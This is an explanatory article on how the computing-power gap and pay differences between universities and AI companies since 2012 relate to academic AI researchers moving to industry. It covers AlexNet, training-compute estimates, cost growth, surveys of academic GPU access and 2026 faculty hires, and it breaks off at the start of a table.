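# Academic compute gaps and the migration of AI researchers to industry since 2012

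## Computing power and university AI research before and after 2012

Since 2012 most advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples and need a great deal of computing power, or compute. Companies could buy far more compute than universities could, and they also offered higher pay. In the same years many academic AI researchers moved to company jobs, and many new PhDs skipped university posts. Until 2014 universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than any other sector, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). By 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of them, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

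The compute gap is the difference between the computing power available to university researchers and to company researchers. It is harder to determine how much of the migration to industry is due to this gap, and how much to pay, than to measure the gap itself. The question matters for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some of this research happens in universities, and another change in how people build AI could leave the researchers there without the means to take part.

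### What training a neural network takes

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To label a photograph, the network multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same, until the last layer gives each possible label a score. The weights start random. During training, a program compares the network's output for an example with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next example, millions or billions of times in all.

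Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much compute a training run took. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, contains a rule of thumb for counting them. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition per example, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find the corrections costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6:

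training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an "example" is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that most leading models now use, in 2017. The first one had about 210 million weights and processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 training steps. The rule gives about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's more careful layer-by-layer count gives a lower figure, 7 × 10^18, mainly because some of the weights sit in a look-up table that needs no arithmetic.

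Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware's speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT (2020) took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, spread over many chips. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% use, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Such figures are rough, and even the entries that Epoch AI marks as "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

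These chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia and others designed them to draw three-dimensional scenes for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Training a neural network requires much the same kind of calculation. Programming GPUs for other purposes was awkward until Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

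Developers of today's general-purpose models train them in stages. The first and usually most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model is trained on an enormous general collection of text, images or sound. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages adapt the model to particular uses with less compute and more human labour. Some developers then publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it, examine its internals and train it further. Other developers keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

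### A university AI group before 2012

Before 2012, a typical academic AI research group was a professor with a few doctoral students. Grants paid for the students and some ordinary computers. In image recognition, the branch where the change came first, datasets typically held tens of thousands of pictures, which these computers could handle.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) names the contributors to each entry in the ImageNet contest, an annual competition in recognising objects in photographs. The lists give an idea of the size of research teams. Japan's National Institute of Informatics had two contributors in 2011, and Oxford had four in 2012. Corporate laboratories contributed to both winning entries before 2012. The electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois won in 2010 with a joint team of about a dozen. Xerox's European research centre won in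 2011 with only two contributors and an error rate of 25.8%.

Research groups differed mostly in expertise. Researchers designed by hand the features their programs looked for, such as particular arrangements of edges, and a good result depended on understanding the task. Many thought this was the only way. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and his collaborators because a network that learned everything from data gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A workable training method had existed since the 1980s, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and much of the field concluded that the idea would not work. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, in hindsight, those networks had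 lacked labelled data and, even more, computing power.

### AlexNet

The ImageNet dataset came from a university. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, began collecting pictures for it and paid online workers to label them. It was meant to cover every noun in English, and eventually held more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. The ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. After two years the best entries were improving only slightly, according to Hsu.

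In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights. The contest let a program make five guesses per picture and counted an error if none was right. In their 2012 paper, the three reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures. With only the contest's training data, the error rate was 16.4%, which would still have won easily.

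Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a consumer model for gamers with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Training took between five and six days on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Krizhevsky and colleagues put much of their ingenuity into working within the limits of this machine. The network was too big for one graphics card, so they put half of it on each and had the halves exchange results only at certain layers. They chose a simpler kind of unit that, in a smaller test network, reached the same training error six times faster than the standard kind. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the standard kind. To get more training data, they made shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. The computer's main processor prepared these copies while the graphics cards were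 busy with the previous batch, so making them added no training time.

A single training run of five or six days on two cards used 10 to 12 GPU-days. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. If both cards had run every day of that year, the project would have used about 730 GPU-days. Even this upper limit was within reach of any research group, since it required only two gaming cards and a year. Later cost figures also usually cover only the final run and leave out the many trial runs before it.

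Before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, also an academic group, had won four image contests in 2011 with neural networks that ran on GPUs. Those contests used smaller datasets and did not persuade the wider field, but AlexNet's result on ImageNet did. By Hsu's account, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before 2012, and almost all did afterwards.

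The new paradigm, which dominated AI from then on, was cheap to enter. The contest data was open to academic teams, the Toronto group had published its GPU code, and the cards were sold in shops. If anything was scarce, it was people who knew how to get such networks to work. Companies noticed this quickly, and Google soon bought the start-up that the three had formed. New ideas, at least, remained cheap to try for some years. Klyman and colleagues put Google's cost for its first transformer in 2017 at less than $1,000, which presumably leaves out salaries and failed attempts. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26 FLOP. That is more than ten million times the compute used for the first transformer.

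### Why larger models kept improving

A network needs many weights to represent fine patterns, but with many weights it can also memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. More data counters this by making general patterns an easier way to reduce the error than memorising. Size and data therefore have to grow together. The formula above multiplies them, so a network with twice the weights, trained on twice the examples, takes four times the compute.

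AlexNet was already limited by both computing power and data. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version small enough for one GPU, with half as many feature detectors in each image-processing layer, its top-five error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. The 1.2 million training pictures were too few for the network's 60 million weights, and without adding shifted and mirrored copies, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

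Other researchers later measured how performance changes as models, data and compute grow, and found regular curves, which the field calls scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the general performance of large language models improves predictably with compute. These laws are empirical, and a laboratory can use them without understanding why a given network works. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. More recently, developers have also made gains by letting models reason longer before answering, which takes compute every time someone uses the model.

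Before researchers could predict how much additional compute would improve a model, a rich laboratory could hire a clever specialist and hope for progress. Once they could make that prediction, the laboratory could buy chips and expect a better model, within limits. Sastry and colleagues stress that compute also differs from data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. A published method can help everyone at once, but a chip does one job at a time, and its owner decides who can use it.

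Methods continued to matter alongside compute. The transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before, but their design made far better use of both. Specialised systems can still do impressive things with little compute. But a better method usually helps most when it runs on a large cluster, so universities could keep contributing important ideas while companies built the leading models.

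### Compute, access and pay

People who discuss the gulf between universities and companies often run together differences in compute, in access to models and data, and in pay.

A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited by Allen and Taufer, found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers in companies may have thousands of GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that accepted papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models) also used a median of four GPUs, though the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Researchers with few GPUs can therefore still publish, but they are limited in which questions they can study, and companies dominate the projects with the highest total computing speed.

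Even a university with a large cluster could be unable to inspect a company's unreleased model or see what data it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed and tested, especially those that companies use only internally. Open-weight models narrow this gap considerably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the most advanced of them are only several months behind the best closed models, and lists safety research among their benefits. They also spare universities the cost of pre-training, though the largest ones need more than four GPUs to run.

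The gap in pay between universities and industry is separate from the gap in computing power. According to Klyman and colleagues, the average computer science professor in the United States earns $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta receive $335,000 in total compensation. The comparison is loose because it sets the salaries of professors across all of computer science against the total compensation of researchers in one sought-after speciality.

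Klyman and colleagues divide the subject into funding, compute and talent, though the differences in funding and compute are largely supposed to explain the difference in talent. They hold that both money and compute drew researchers away from universities, which is plausible, but their totals for departures do not show how much each contributed. A professor who joined a large technology company typically got a higher salary, a bigger cluster and the company's data at the same time.

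## How the cost of experiments outgrew university budgets

University groups could afford experiments on AlexNet's scale in 2012, and the chips they could buy improved every year after that. But for more than a decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the chips improved.

### Compute grew faster than chips became cheaper

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, implies a doubling every two years. Compute for the leading models grew even faster at first, doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 according to *AI and Compute*. In late 2015, a class of large models appeared that took 10 to 100 times as much compute as typical models of the time.

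Growth has been slower since then, though still very fast. In *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

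Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. The training time of leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects training time to stop growing around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

Cheaper computing offset only part of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Over a longer period the improvement is impressive. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Even so, dividing the growth in compute by the growth in performance per dollar shows that a leading training run became much more expensive every year:

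5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times the cost of the year before

Epoch AI itself estimates that training costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year. That is close to the rate of about 3.4 used here, but partly by luck, since the two rates cover different years and chips are not the only cost. The share of a leading run that a university group with a constant budget could pay for shrank by a factor of about 3.4 each year. At that rate, it would be more than 400 times smaller after five years.

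Median research spending at US computing departments that grant PhDs rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Allen and Taufer. Costs that rise 3.5-fold a year grow about 500-fold in the same time. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A US computing department at the 90th percentile recently spent $45.5 million a year on research, so Anthropic's spending in that quarter would have funded a year of research at about 220 such departments. However, some of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers rather than research.

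Governments and universities also built larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of leading government and academic systems grew 1.9-fold. In March 2025, the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

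### Who trained the large models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied who trained the models that needed the most compute, using a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models. They counted a model as notable if it improved on the best known results, was historically important or ranked among the most cited 10% of publications from its period. They left out models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies reach users more easily than universities do. They then examined the quarter of models that took the most compute relative to others of the same period.

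Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have led since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Joint teams of academics and company researchers have accounted for about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics also moved into company jobs through these joint projects.

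The imbalance was greatest for large self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing words in a text. Developers released 23 models with more than a billion weights in 2022. Industry laboratories built 16 of these alone, and academic institutions built one. The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. A notable share of the large models from outside industry came from China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence pay for large training runs.

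More recent counts tilt even further towards industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry produced 87, or 91.6%. Joint teams produced five, other organisations two and academia one. Between 2014 and 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, produced 26 each.

The 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the series that ended at 81%, because it covers all notable models instead of the quarter with the most compute, and the criteria for notability have changed. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model now also qualifies if it has more than a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train. Both criteria favour companies. A model also counts as joint work only if at least 30% of its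 authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry, so a company paper with one or two professors among many authors counts as industry. These rules probably make the academic contribution look somewhat smaller than it is, but they could hardly explain a ratio of 87 to one.

### Hardware and research topics

Notable models are a small part of AI research, so Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at ordinary papers. At NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine-learning conferences, teams with industry authors reported hardware with, on average, about five times the peak speed of academic teams' hardware. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while many of the others had hardware similar to that of academic teams.

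It is unclear how many papers this comparison includes. The caption of the hardware graph gives 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519 and training compute figures for only 109 models. The larger number may be the number of papers the researchers searched, not the number in which they found hardware details. The fivefold difference is therefore best read as a rough average.

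To study the link between compute and research topics, Besiroglu and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. They took the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, and counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". The share of papers by purely academic teams fell as these words became more common in a subfield, by 1.73% for each 10% rise. The decrease was larger in language research, at 2.43% in natural language processing as a whole, 2.18% in machine translation and 2.76% in language modelling. Over the same period, compute-related words increased by an average of 33.0% in industry abstracts and 17.8% in academic ones.

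The graph of this result has a slope of −0.122, which does not obviously match 1.73%. If the slope gives the change in the academic share for a proportional change in word use, a 10% rise in word use lowers the share by 1.22 percentage points (0.122 × 10). The two figures agree if 1.73% is a relative decrease and the share started at about 70%, because 1.22 is about 1.7% of 70. Besiroglu and colleagues do not state a starting share, so this is only a likely explanation. On the same reading, a doubling of compute-related words would go with a loss of about 12 points, much smaller than the fall from 65% to 10% among large-scale models.

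Keyword counts are a weak measure of compute. The list includes "size", "days", "months", "memory", "costs" and "engineering", which appear in papers of every kind. A paper on making a model small enough for a phone would score highly for "latency", "memory" and "footprint". Besiroglu and colleagues also built the list from the abstracts of papers on models that took at least 10^19 FLOP, many of them from companies, and it includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "175b", which refer to particular company models. The count may therefore partly measure how much a field writes in the style of industry papers. The negative relationship did hold when they made reasonable changes to the list. But commercial interest in a subject could bring in both company authors and bigger experiments, and keyword counts can't distinguish that from academics leaving a field because they lacked GPUs.

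Academics could also stay in these fields by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

### What a university group could train in 2024

The figure of four GPUs for a typical academic comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024 the team, based at Brown University, used social media, word of mouth and university chat groups to invite academic AI researchers to take a survey. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them PhD students. This is a small sample of volunteers, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

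Typical respondents could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest generation of data-centre chip. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train, however many machines the university owns.

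Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how such equipment performed on models whose makers had published enough detail for others to repeat the training, including the Pythia family of language models. The table gives their estimates for one complete pre-training run and approximate hardware prices from September 2024. The RTX 3090 is a desktop card, and the A100 and H100 are data-centre chips.

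| Model | 4 RTX 3090s (about $13,000) | 4 A100s (about $85,000) | 8 A100s (about $160,000) | 8 H100s (about $250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Pythia, 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

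These times are shorter than many academics would have expected. The developers of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model originally trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s could do the same training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With ordinary software settings, they would have needed 41 days. The saving came mainly from a compiler that translated the model into instructions tuned to the GPU, and from hand-optimised routines that replaced some of the standard ones. Other methods save memory, which matters most for larger models and for GPUs with little memory. A program can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed, divide the weights and related data among the GPUs, or move some of that data to the computer's main memory. Each method takes extra time, but the freed memory lets a GPU process more examples at once, and on several GPUs training was often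 faster overall. Finding the best combination took a few hours of trials for each model and type of GPU.

The estimates are optimistic in other ways. Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few timed training steps rather than training the models to the end. They also repeated known recipes, whereas a researcher with a new idea needs many runs to find settings that work. Later small models are often trained on far more text. OLMo-1B, another open model of about the same size, was trained on ten times as much as Pythia, and that much text would lengthen the training from 18 days to about six months.

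By their count, training the 1-billion-weight Pythia model takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 260,000 times as much. At the speed of the Pythia run, the four A100s would need about 13,000 years to train Grok 4. A university group with a good server could therefore pre-train small models for controlled experiments, but it could not come close to training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

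Only 17% of the respondents said they pre-trained models, and those models had fewer than a billion weights. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for work such as running finished models, training small ones and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further for a particular task). Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field loses something when academics give up pre-training experiments. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that links images to text. Researchers first credited much of its success to one feature of its training method, and controlled experiments did not show until 2023 that this feature mattered less than they had thought.

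A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also points to groups working with few GPUs. In its survey of 229 first authors, about half or more of the projects each year used one to four GPUs. Academic senior authors wrote 4,851 of the foundation model papers in the study, compared with 1,425 from industry, but only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training. Published GPU counts are probably too low. Only about one paper in six gave a count, and in 65 of the 140 cases where the study's team could compare a paper with its author's own account, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the final version.

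### Why universities did not simply buy more

Some research grants can cover a $250,000 server with eight H100s, but grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that in the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation's total funding held steady while the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the success rate dropped from 26% to 19%. More of the money went to fewer, larger projects. Some funders also expect a university to promise its own money, buildings or staff before they award anything. Researchers receive no funding for the time they spend on proposals that fail.

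Hardware also ages quickly. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the same money buys a machine about seven times as fast five years later. A university that replaces its cluster only when a new grant arrives will use outdated chips for much of the time between grants.

Renting from a cloud company avoids a large upfront purchase but costs more over time. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the real difference is smaller. Still, the price gap helps explain why 85% of their respondents had no cloud budget.

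Universities would have needed engineers as well as money for chips. A large training run splits one model across many machines that must constantly exchange results, and when a chip fails, someone has to find the fault and restart the work. Companies employ specialists for this. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities seldom have such staff and that PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams.

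Large clusters also need power and space. The biggest company data centres now draw about a gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes. Epoch AI lists the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, a university cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s would need about 1.6 megawatts around the clock, plus cooling and a suitable building. It is hard to say how often these requirements have stopped a university from building a cluster. Khandelwal and colleagues asked about GPUs, budgets and network connections, but not about power or floor space.

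Many leading company laboratories belong to firms that own cloud computing services. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers at such companies often get computing time free or at a discount, along with staff who know how to use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Amazon also design some of their own chips and get them at close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e chip bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300.

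### Whether researchers felt short of compute

Although universities found compute hard to get for these reasons, many researchers may not have needed much more of it. In June and July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. CSET reported the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives further statistics from the same survey. The survey received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, from lists of about 31,000 authors and company researchers. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

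Most respondents to a survey by Gelles and colleagues thought people mattered more than compute. When asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. The figure was 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the past two years because they did not have enough compute.

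Academics spent less on compute than company researchers, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project and were about equally worried about future access. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

These answers can be consistent with the compute gap. Equal GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of compute. By the specifications that Khandelwal and colleagues list, an A100 performs more than four times as many operations per second as an RTX 3090. Researchers also fit their plans to their equipment. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a person would truthfully report no shortage, even if they had chosen their research questions because of the compute gap.

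The survey also covers the whole field, not just the most expensive part, which the figures on notable models describe. Respondents who used the most compute worried most about having enough, especially the academics among them. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute limits a small minority of researchers, particularly those working on foundation models. That was reasonable in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. Two years later, more than a third of the papers at the eight conferences in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* were about foundation models, although many of those papers needed only a few GPUs.

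CSET's forecast has held up less well. Its announcement for a talk on this research, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, described growth in the largest models' computing needs as slowing, but Epoch AI's later estimates still show fivefold growth a year. The survey's respondents had similar expectations to CSET's. While 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's.

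The shortage of talent also depends partly on what companies do. A professor who cannot find a good engineer or postdoc may be losing candidates to company salaries, company clusters or both, and the survey would count each case as a lack of people. When CSET asked academics what might make them leave for industry, most did not name compute as a major factor, though heavy users of compute were more likely to consider it important. But the academic responses came only from people still at universities, so they excluded anyone who had already left for a bigger cluster.

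## What companies offered and why researchers accepted

The offers researchers accepted, and the reasons they and their colleagues gave, provide some evidence on whether pay or compute drew them to industry.

### Hires from 2013 to 2025

In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, the start-up that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed after AlexNet's win. Hinton kept his position at the University of Toronto. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a Chinese essay on why leading scientists joined AI companies, describes the deal as an exchange in which the university supplied ideas and people, the company supplied data, compute and feedback from its products, and papers remained widely public. A shortage of compute can hardly have forced the three out, since they had just changed their field with two gaming graphics cards, but Google's computers may still have attracted them.

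Yann LeCun joined Facebook the same year to set up its AI laboratory, FAIR. The Chinese essay compares company laboratories at the time to a university's rich neighbours. Researchers could hold posts at both, and they earned prestige by publishing. OpenAI, founded in 2015, at first promised to share its code and patents and to encourage its researchers to publish.

Also in 2015, Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which set off the first well-known dispute over companies hiring away much of an academic laboratory's staff. A roboticist who leaves with dozens of others keeps many of the colleagues they would lose by leaving alone, and anyone who stays behind loses those colleagues. One departure can therefore make the next more likely even if pay and equipment stay the same.

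By 2025, the largest offers were much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*). Another Meta recruit, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received a package worth up to $1.5 billion. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reports that he has since decided to leave.

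These figures are weak evidence of what companies offer professors. The researcher with the $250 million offer, for example, had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. But such offers may have raised pay for junior researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that some new PhDs with no professional experience were getting offers at levels that companies used to reserve for directors and executives.

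### The professors who left in 2026

In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that professors were leaving for AI companies noticeably faster than before. 张 summarises the report in Chinese in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. In July Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. It was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

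Companies also hired people who do not build AI models. Tiku's Washington Post report *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) describes three economists who moved after the start of May. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, while Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Jones started on June 30 and studies AI and economic growth, and lists Jelani Nelson, Berkeley's head of computer science, among Anthropic's July recruits. On July 23 the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics, and minutes later he announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

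Jones, Imas, Korinek and Tsimerman all took leave instead of resigning. So did Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who is OpenAI's chief economist.

The Atlantic roughly counted the current and former professors at four leading AI companies and found at least 80, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The count includes people who left years ago, and neither it nor lists of well-known names show what share of professors moved.

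### The parts of an offer

Companies pay researchers partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. Equity usually vests, which means employees receive it in instalments and lose the rest if they leave early. Its value depends on what investors will pay for the shares, so it can rise steeply before a company goes public. Fortune (2026) reports that some equity packages could make early employees billionaires. The average pay gap between industry and academia is far smaller, though among the top 1% of AI researchers it had reached about $1.5 million a year, according to a figure cited by 爱范儿.

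A recruit also gets to use the company's compute, data and unreleased models. Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, that employees of the leading laboratories work with models months ahead of those the public can use. They cite an OpenAI figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the company's median researcher works. If that is roughly right, early access could help even someone who never trains a model, such as a mathematician.

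Economists may be drawn by records of how millions of people use a chatbot, but these records may be less useful than outsiders expect. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Watching a company reorganise its work around such an agent would show this, so an economist who moves for the data might find that the most important evidence is at other firms.

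Companies also employ engineers who keep large experiments running. According to 爱范儿, a university researcher has to apply for grants, make purchases and wait in queues, while at a company the same person can start at once with existing models, private data and hundreds of engineers. This picture of company life is rather idealised, but the relief from grant writing is probably real, especially now that grants are harder to win.

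Leave and joint posts let researchers accept these offers without giving up a university position. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider interview. Meta has offered some students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv places at FAIR while they study for a doctorate at a local university. Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press report that names Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote Meta's first Llama paper, as former students in this programme.

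Ken Forbus, a computer science professor, said in an article published by the telecoms company Verizon that some professors who were also vice-presidents at technology companies found that their company duties took over their time.

### A simple model of the choice

Economists would describe the decision as a comparison. A researcher moves when

extra pay + value of better research conditions > value of independence, students and tenure

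Each term is the amount, in dollars a year, that a particular researcher would pay for it. Research conditions include compute, data, unreleased models, engineers and time saved on grants. Independence includes choosing one's own subject and publishing the results.

Suppose a professor values independence, students and tenure at $400,000 a year. A company offers $250,000 in extra pay and better research conditions, which the professor values at another $200,000. The total is $450,000, so the professor moves. With only one of the two, the professor would stay. Because the move needed both, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the decision was due to compute.

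If the extra pay were $1.5 million, the professor would take the job even if the company had no GPUs. So compute can matter less to the decision as pay rises, even while the compute gap widens. Compute should matter most to people with good but not spectacular offers.

Freedom to publish seems to be worth a substantial amount of pay to researchers, but not enough on its own to offset the gap between company and university salaries. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which company research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that prohibited it. On the average company pay that Klyman and colleagues give, 20% is $67,000 a year, or about 30% of the gap between that pay and the average professor's salary. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the pay comparison is loose and many company researchers can publish some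 of their work.

The parts of an offer should attract different people at different times:

| Part of the offer | Who should be most likely to move | When moves should increase |
|---|---|---|
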